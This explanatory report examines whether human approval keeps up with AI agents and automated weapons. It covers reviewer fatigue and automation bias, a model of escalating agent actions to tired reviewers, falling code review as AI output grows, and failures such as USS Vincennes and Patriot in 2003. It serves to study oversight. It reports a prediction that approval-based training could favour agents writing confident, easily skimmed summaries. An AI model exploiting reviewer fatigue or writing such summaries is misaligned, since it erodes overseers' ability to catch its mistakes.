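Participants who saw the advice first worked nearly twice as fast with timers, and their average score hardly changed. But they followed 59 percent of the bad advice with timers, compared with 41 percent without. A manager who tracked only speed and average quality would miss this. For reviewers whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes, how often they follow bad advice matters far more than their average score, which is high mostly because the AI is usually right.

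In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant increase in how often participants followed bad advice. This may be because participants who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. If reviewers in an office behave the same way, those who become less careful during a busy morning may not become more careful again in a quiet afternoon. However, the puzzles were artificial, and everything needed to check the advice was on the screen, which is seldom true of a real plan.

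Experts resist this pressure better, but not completely. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working detector that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

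The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small increase. At these averages, a pathologist who first estimated 20 percent and then saw the AI suggest 40 percent would give a final answer of 29.6 percent without the countdown and 30.8 percent with it.

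The countdown also did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often. With or without it, in 7 percent of cases a pathologist who had correctly judged whether an image passed a clinically important threshold switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but this comparison uses only 19 cases on each side, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. They also caution that pathologists at work feel more pressure from a pile of cases than from a countdown. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. This gives some support to Bainbridge's worry, because a profession that loses practice would lose some of the protection that experience gives.

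Higher stakes don't obviously improve a reviewer's judgment. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and led participants to lean more on AI advice. Some participants also risked losing money. They took longer over their decisions but, on balance, became worse at telling good advice from bad, although the researchers had expected the risk to sharpen their judgment.

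### Can asking a person more often make things worse?

If every approval uses up some of a reviewer's attention, a company that sends more actions to the reviewer might stop fewer dangerous ones. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest are escalated to a person. Lowering the threshold escalates more actions.

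The reviewer in the model is simulated. Turan assumes that this reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C, and then gets steadily worse. After n reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

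Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. If the software escalates too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead without anyone seeing them, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer is too tired to notice the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If everything is escalated |
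|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64 percent of actions lets through 42 percent. The reviewer examines 45 fewer actions and judges the rest more accurately, which more than makes up for the dangerous actions the software approves.

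Turan says this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and that nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real reviewers of agents' actions. Anthropic's results also show a decline, but from a much lower starting point. Turan's reviewer falls from 100 percent to 20 percent, so sparing that reviewer's attention can stop many dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent. Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, keeping them fresh would have recovered at most 12 percentage points.

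The result also depends on the software's ranking. If the actions it lets through were as dangerous as the ones it escalates, escalating less would never help, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five, and nobody catches those that go ahead automatically. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous because he deliberately chose hard cases. In ordinary work nearly all actions are safe, so not reviewing the safest-looking ones should let fewer dangerous actions through than it does in the model, if the software can tell which actions are safe.

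It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a miss. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions as each. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than that, but some apparent failures of attention are probably differences of opinion.

### The case for protecting the reviewer, and what has evidence behind it

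Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the usual way of supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users lose practice. They also face more material than they can follow, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads smoothly. The paper adds that developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. It predicts that if tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour agents that write them, which will make the next reviewer's job even harder. It doesn't show a deployed agent that has learned this habit from such training.

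They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the situation is still changing. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which is modest evidence of adaptation, though nobody has shown that they interrupt at the right moments.

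They propose several kinds of remedy and recommend using many at once. Deliberate friction, the remedy with the most direct evidence, makes reviewers think before approving, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the AI's. In Swaroop's experiment, participants with timers who answered before seeing the advice followed 44 percent of the bad advice, compared with 59 percent for those who saw the advice first. Those who answered first also spent 14 more seconds on each puzzle, about a third longer.

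Making people answer before they see an AI's advice may help only some of them. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues separated participants who habitually followed bad advice from those who didn't. Under time pressure, the habitual followers scored 70 percent on hard puzzles when they had to answer first and 55 percent when they saw the advice first. The others took longer when they answered first and were not significantly more accurate. Since people's tendency to follow bad advice was fairly stable during the experiment, a company could in principle require only the habitual followers to answer first. In plan review, though, answering first would mean sketching one's own plan, which could easily take longer than reading the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that hold them back in this way.

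Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between working with and without AI, and goes together with compulsory breaks and shifts. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a trial of it with people who supervise agents. Anthropic's data suggest that bringing in a fresh tester after 50 requests might roughly triple the share of dangerous commands caught, but the fresh tester would still miss five out of six.

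Separating the approver from the beneficiary is meant to stop people from approving work too readily because they want it finished. This measure also hasn't been tested in a trial. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they had little to gain from any particular command, so a lack of personal interest doesn't by itself make people careful. An independent approver also knows less about what the user originally asked for, and may need longer to work out whether an action is out of place.

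Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors mainly to measure reviewers, but doing so might also help them catch more errors. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. And if reviewers know that one request in 20 is a test, bad requests are no longer rare, which removes one reason for missing them. At that rate, the tests would add about 5 percent to reviewers' reading. Anthropic's experiment shows that the measurement works on a large scale, but each tester met only one planted command, so it can't show whether repeated tests keep people alert.

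## What happens to review when AI produces plans faster than people can read them?

In theory, an agent that drafts a plan in 2 minutes soon outpaces a reviewer who needs 15 minutes to read it. Software companies are the best place to check whether this happens in practice, because their programmers adopted AI agents early and their tools record most of what reviewers do.

### Why the evidence comes from software

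A programmer usually proposes a change to shared software as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, send back or approve before it is merged. The website that hosts the code, often GitHub, stores the time of each step and the text of every comment. Companies also list their tasks in trackers such as Jira. Few other kinds of approval are recorded so completely. In a talk on the AI Engineer site, Nicholas Arcolano, then head of research at the analytics company Jellyfish, described combining these records with data on which AI tools programmers use.

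Unlike a plan, a pull request contains finished work, so the reviewer can run automatic tests on the code. If a fault turns up after merging, the team can usually restore the earlier version. Nobody can test a payment to a supplier this way, and getting the money back may be impossible. Rejecting a plan wastes less work than rejecting a pull request, but in both kinds of review, nothing takes effect until someone approves it. Tests and reverts make skipping review less dangerous, so software companies will probably skip it sooner than companies whose mistakes are permanent.

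*The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) notes that software changes have always sat in queues waiting for a reviewer, but that until recently writing code usually took longer than reviewing it. By February 2026, the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting, according to the same article.

### Why queues lengthen abruptly

Suppose one reviewer clears an average of 4 items an hour. If an item arrived exactly every 20 minutes and each took exactly 15 minutes to review, nothing would ever wait. But requests come in clumps, and some take much longer than others. The simplest model of a queue assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the reviewer takes items in order. The mean delay in hours, from an item's arrival to the end of its review, is then

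1 / (4 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Mean delay | Mean number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.5 | 88% | 2 hours | 7 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours | 19 |
| 3.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 39 |
| 4 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

When arrivals rise from 3 to 3.8 an hour, the work grows by 27 percent and the delay becomes five times as long. A reviewer with a quarter of the day free can clear a cluster of requests during quiet spells, but one with 5 percent free takes a very long time to catch up. At 4 arrivals an hour, the average delay keeps growing because the reviewer can't make up the minutes lost whenever the queue was empty.

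When reviewers are near capacity, a small cut in review also shortens delays a lot. At 3.8 arrivals an hour, cutting review time from 15 minutes per item to 14 reduces the mean delay from 5 hours to about 2. Letting one item in ten through unread instead reduces it to about 1.7 hours. A manager who tries either will see the backlog shrink almost at once.

Real queues seldom grow without end, because reviewers hurry or ask colleagues for help, and authors hold work back. The model is more useful for showing how suddenly a company that had been keeping up may have to choose between longer waits and less review.

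### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one company as it went through this. (Hao He, the lead author, is not the He of the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment.) The unnamed company sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company set no limit on their use of the AI tools.

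The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer who still read everything would have had far more than twice as much to read.

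They didn't read everything. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. He and colleagues also counted substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment. These fell from about 39 to about 21 percent of pull requests. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume gives rough numbers for how the work changed:

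| | Share before | Share after | Number before, per 100 pull requests | Number after, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. It is hard to explain that doubling by better code alone, though some silent approvals are reasonable, since a correct one-line fix may need no comment.

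Delays rose before substantive review became less common. Through 2025, the time from first draft to merging grew for the slowest tenth of changes, and the threshold for that group peaked near 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because fewer changes received substantive review and, late in the period, the company started sending some through AI review and automatic approval. For changes that did receive substantive review, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

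Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI's work less thoroughly than other work. He et al. compared AI-labelled changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled changes were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging.

The company measured success by counting merged changes and gave no credit for reading them, which may have encouraged the shift. But the review figures come from one company with no comparison group, and He and colleagues present them as a description of what happened, not as a measured effect of AI. The company is also likely to be further along than most, because it was so keen on AI and had no cap on spending.

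### Did the unread changes do harm?

The company's reverts give no sign that quality collapsed, since they made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. After merging an AI-labelled change, people had to fix something in the same collection of code within 7 or 14 days more often than after other changes. But they also added new features more often, by nearly the same margin, so it seems they were simply busier.

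This is good evidence against a flood of obviously broken code, but much weaker evidence about serious faults that are rare or hidden. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. When fewer people have read the code, fewer can notice a security hole. If one change in 5,000 contained such a hole, the whole data set would contain about 39 of them, and reverting every one would raise the revert rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

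Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time to fix, or new ones in AI-written code. The study had no data from the company's issue tracker to show which.

Another, more favourable explanation for the flat revert rate is that the lost reviews weren't catching much. People may have skipped mostly trivial changes, and AI reviewers may have caught some of what people would have caught. Under the break-even rule, these reviews would be worth little if either p or d were low. Planting known faults, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would help to settle the question.

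### Hundreds of firms where review got slower

Most companies haven't tripled their output, and evidence from a much larger group suggests that their reviewers have kept reading. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, study companies that use Jellyfish. They updated their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, on 14 November 2026, and Jellyfish has published their post *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*.

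Chen and Stratton distinguish AI assistants, which complete code that people mostly write themselves, from agents, which write and submit code when instructed. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they worked out when each firm adopted these tools from direct measures of AI use and from activity on GitHub. Since firms adopted at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in firms that had just adopted with changes in others over the same months.

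Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the November version, which has five more months of data and finds larger effects. The October figures below come from UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

| After a firm adopts agents | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | more than 700 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
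| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Time from submission | +49% (to merging) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Finished tasks in Jira | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The October version reported that agents produced more code without more finished software. The November version weakens that claim, because finished tasks now seem to rise a little. Agents may have improved in the additional months, though the sample of firms also changed. The finding about review became stronger, with the increase in delay going from 49 percent in October to 56 percent in November, but the comparison is rough because the two figures measure slightly different things. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the October increase in days, from 7.03 to 10.48.

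In the November version, a change waits 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to pick it up, and the review itself then takes 58.5 percent longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms also shifted time from writing code to reviewing it, with coding labour falling by 22.7 percent and review labour rising by 43.4 percent. Lines of code grew by 44 percent, so review time per line stayed about the same. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

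Because of these results, Woodruff, who writes about software design, withdrew his claim, published two days earlier, that most teams whose output surges end up rubber-stamping it. He now describes review as a safeguard working under a heavy load. He notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports in Jira are weak evidence about serious failures in use. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

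The rise in comments is weak evidence of closer reading, because AI tools may have written most of the new ones. In the October version, AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of all review comments. If the 35 percent increase in comments per pull request includes theirs, and they wrote almost none before, people's comments rose by only about 4 percent. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that reviewers also sent back nearly twice as large a share of pull requests for changes. This is better evidence that somebody was reading them.

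Adding reviewers is difficult because most reviews need someone who already knows the code. Woodruff reports that the reviewer was already familiar with the code in 82.8 percent of reviews. A firm can shift its experienced programmers from writing to reviewing, but once they spend most of their time reviewing, a new employee needs months to become a useful replacement.

Other studies also find that the work left to people limits the gain from AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks, and their review times were 91 percent longer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in producing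 software. This means that when AI work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human effort, firms use only about 2.5 percent more of it for each unit of human effort. At that rate, cheaper code can't make up for a shortage of people to check it.

### More code, fewer comments per line

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, are a third source of evidence on review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who work on AI safety, examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Their data covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. This is a minimum, because many people use AI without leaving a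 trace.

The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80 percent for those with no sign of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight the figures by contributor, so that a few very productive people no longer dominate the result.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana submits 90 changes with AI and 10 without, and reviewers look at 70 percent of each kind. Ben submits 10 with AI and 90 without, and reviewers look at 90 percent of each kind. Overall, reviewers look at 72 percent of the AI changes and 88 percent of the others. The gap exists because Ana uses AI more and gets less review, even though each person's AI changes are reviewed as often as their other work. So neither the open-source figures nor those from He and colleagues' company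 give much reason to think that reviewers treat a change differently because AI wrote it.

Volume does seem to matter. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes and had at least 300 merged in a single quarter. Reviewers looked at about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30 percent by the end of the study. Among projects active throughout, the fall was smaller, to a median of 40 percent. The researchers chose the accounts by volume, not by whether they used AI, and some may be doing routine updates that need little review.

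Reviewers also wrote fewer comments for the amount of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI, and to 46 percent for the rest. These figures cover only changes that a person reviewed, so unreviewed changes don't explain the fall. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35 percent. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that reviewers are writing about as many comments in total as they used to.

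A low comment rate doesn't prove that people read less carefully, because AI-written code is often wordier and a reviewer may leave obvious faults to an AI reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention. Some researchers at the companies developing the most advanced AI do admit to reading less. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

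### Longer waits or unread work?

Sometimes work waits longer for review, and sometimes it goes through unread. Which happens seems to depend mainly on how far output outgrows the number of people who can review it. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests grew by about a third, managers moved experienced people into reviewing, and changes waited longer but still got read. In the company He and colleagues studied, output tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Changes there waited longer for much of 2025, and then a growing share went through with no person reading them.

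That company differed in more than its growth. It also set a target that rewarded merging and adopted AI reviewers quickly, and its engineers could revert mistakes. Any of these could have made skipping review more attractive, but we can't tell from one company which mattered most. People are probably more willing to wait for review under the opposite conditions, particularly when an approver is personally accountable for a mistake that nobody can undo.

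Chen and Stratton's projection shows why firms that now wait for review may stop. They estimate that software output will rise 57.8 percent by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, they estimate a rise of 341.4 percent. Woodruff worries that managers will seek the larger increase by approving more changes automatically, because this shortens approval time just as faster reading would.

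A company that reviews agents' plans could make the same mistake. If the number of plans is rising but the number of reviewers isn't, and approvals are getting faster, the most likely explanation is that reviewers are reading less of each plan or skipping some plans altogether.

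## What became of human approval in air and missile defence?

A software company can leave changes in a queue when its reviewers fall behind, but an air-defence crew can't hold off an incoming missile until someone approves the shot to stop it. Armed forces faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. They responded by building weapons with some settings in which a person approves each shot and others in which the person only watches.

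### How many seconds a person gets

A warship's radar might first see a missile skimming the waves when it is 20 km away, because the curve of the earth hides it at longer range. The missile would then arrive in 67 seconds if it flew at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 24 seconds if it flew at 850 metres a second.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 3 km away so that wreckage doesn't reach the ship. Suppose also that the crew needs 10 seconds to confirm that the radar echo is real and work out what it is.

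| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it reaches the ship | 67 s | 24 s |
| Time until it is 3 km away | 57 s | 20 s |
| Left after the interceptor's 3-second flight | 54 s | 17 s |
| Left after 10 seconds to identify the missile | 44 s | 7 s |

An officer who needs 5 seconds per decision could judge eight slow missiles one after another, but only one fast missile. If four fast missiles arrive together, the officer has to approve all four shots at once, without judging each target separately. If the radar has wrongly included a friendly aircraft in the group, the officer would approve a shot at it too.

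A crew would also like time for a second shot in case the first misses, so the first interceptor might have to meet the missile 10 km out. The fast missile gets there 12 seconds after the crew first sees it, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds. The crew would therefore have to fire within 2 seconds of first seeing the missile, long before identifying it.

Earlier detection helps more than faster deciding. If an aircraft or satellite spots the fast missile at 40 km, the crew has 31 seconds to decide instead of 7. Sean Gainey, a retired general who led the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued in October 2026 for more early warning from space for this reason, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*. Better sensors are expensive, but they make it possible to keep human approval without accepting more risk.

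### From approving shots to choosing a setting

Patriot, a US Army system that fires interceptors at aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. In automatic mode, both have much less to do.

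The Army's use of the automatic mode changed over time, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He writes that the mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting anything else. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly aircraft. Early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that the software handled ambiguous cases too poorly to be used against ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

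In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army came home very confident in Patriot, according to Hawley, and kept automatic mode as the normal setting, not just one for an unusual threat, while it cut crews' training and experience.

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, relies on rules that the crew enters beforehand. Each rule gives conditions, such as a range of speeds and altitudes, and an action to take when a radar contact meets them. The action may be to alert an officer or label the contact an enemy. Aegis can also fire by itself if the crew has switched on a rule that allows it, and people can then only veto the shot.

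Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for a ship's last line of defence, goes furthest in removing human approval. It can find, track and shoot at a target without help because it works at a range of about 1.5 km, which a fast missile crosses in less than 2 seconds. Nobody could approve each burst in that time, so the crew's main decision is whether to let the gun fire at all.

As these weapons become more automatic, the human decision moves earlier. A commander who picks a setting has more time than an operator facing a missile, but knows less about what will appear on the radar. Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may fire, also move decisions earlier.

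### USS Vincennes: approval based on a wrong reading

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's Aegis recordings and the crew's testimony. A person, not an automatic mode, decided to fire. The ship's standing orders allowed only the captain and one other officer to release weapons, and the one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

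The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator picked up a single signal of a kind associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

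When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the ship told its headquarters that it intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The crew broadcast warnings and got no reply. At 20 miles the captain, Will Rogers, decided to wait. Then an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing and the Aegis data showed this throughout. Rogers fired less than a minute later.

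Human approval was therefore already in place, and headquarters had also approved the captain's decision. That second approval added little because headquarters was relying on the ship's own report of an F-14. Another approver with the same information would probably have agreed too.

An independent look at the altitude would have been more useful. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct figure on the console in front of him and didn't check it. The large screens Rogers used couldn't show altitude in real time. Statements from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also matched the recordings. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer into the advisory seat, which left an inexperienced officer in the job where someone might have caught the mistake.

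The two senior commanders who reviewed the investigation, both judging their own forces, disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had not answered, and could have attacked from its real altitude. Rogers already believed he faced an F-14 when he held his fire at 20 miles, so that label alone wasn't enough to make him shoot. By the time he fired, he had the report of a descent, but the aircraft was also much closer, and the evidence can't show how much each influenced him.

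People who faced no threat also repeated the wrong information after the emergency, until someone read the recordings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said publicly that the airliner was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and outside its usual air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

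An earlier decision had made the mistake more likely. Task-force guidance told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew had to presume the airliner was hostile until they had evidence otherwise. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance. By contrast, one of the ship's automatic rules labelled contacts as enemies only if they were above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and the airliner was at 13,500 feet and about 380 knots. Automatic fire would not necessarily have been safer, because a rule written to catch an F-14 that ignored warnings might have matched the airliner.

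### Patriot in 2003: a system that crews had learned to trust

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

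The difficulty was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate could make a large share of Patriot's targets friendly. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, which the board described as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Two mistaken shootings is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties. But only nine of Patriot's eleven targets were real missiles, so it was wrong in 18 percent of the cases where it fired.

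The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator control over the system's major actions. It also blamed the very poor performance of the electronic signals meant to identify friendly aircraft, and weak links between Patriot and other radar systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

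In the first incident, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew was allowed to fire in self-defence. Hawley writes that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An extra approval by the same crew would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew trusted the classification and had little other information. A working identification signal or a link to another radar might have saved it.

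After that shooting, commanders tried to add a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference made a false missile appear on the screens. The officer directing several batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no real missile to track, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

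More human approval might have helped here if it had applied to the right decision. The person at the check controlled the launchers, but nobody had to decide whether this radar track was a real missile. If the software had required a separate decision on that, someone would have had a reason to look for other evidence. An Army board later concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended reprimanding the officer, but Hawley considered that hindsight.

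The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. This strictest form of human approval was never tested, because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended. Hawley thinks the Air Force's approval would often have come too late to stop one.

Hawley puts more weight on crews' skill than on the mode they use. He blames short training built around rote drills, and argues that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice, because nobody at the console can tell when to intervene. A general investigating the shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* summarises the two main recommendations Hawley's laboratory gave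 the Army as restoring effective operator control and reconsidering how much expertise crews need.

In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automation, so he had a stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about operator control, and the Army changed its training to include cases like those of 2003. By 2017, according to Hawley, training was still too short, and similar errors still occurred in tests that departed from the script. He nonetheless thinks automatic fire is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

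### Golden Dome and the shift towards automation

The level of human control may also be adjustable in Golden Dome, the US government's planned missile shield. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that the first stage is due by 2028 and the full version by 2035. On 14 September 2026 Golden Dome's programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, but that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation".

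There is a good argument for this approach. Human approval is most useful in peacetime, when there is also the most time for it. Almost anything that looks like an attack then is a false alarm, so a person who checks it is likely to prevent a disaster. In a mass attack, nearly every contact is hostile, and checking each one would let missiles through.

But the two failures happened between those extremes. In both 1988 and 2003, there was a real threat, and most of what flew nearby was harmless. In Iraq, a commander looking only at the threat would have moved towards automation, because incoming missiles did need a fast response. However, there were 4,000 friendly flights for each incoming missile, which was a reason for more checking. Any rule for choosing the setting should therefore consider how many harmless aircraft or launches are in view, as well as how fast the threat is moving.

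Guetlein's remarks leave open who would decide that the threat has accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) raise this question in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and ask what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. They support Golden Dome and write from the contractors' point of view, so they have reason to want the government to buy decision software. But they are right that putting interceptors in orbit makes the problem harder. An interceptor can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, and only if its orbit brings it within range. If an enemy launches hundreds of missiles, nobody will have time to assign each interceptor by hand. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write the rules and rehearse them before it fields the first interceptor.

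In January 2024 a drone attacked Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. Nobody fired an interceptor at the drone, which arrived as a friendly one was returning. A crew that hesitates can lose lives too, though it is natural to demand more approval after a mistaken shooting.

The Pentagon is also asking industry for AI software that combines sensor data about space and missile threats and displays the result within 5 seconds, preferably 2, Military Times reports. A 5-second delay would use up most of the 7 seconds in the earlier example, though long-range missiles allow more time. The software should support workflows with a person in the loop, on the loop, or absent. According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, argued for replacing isolated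 systems that depend on decisions at human speed with a network that responds in milliseconds.

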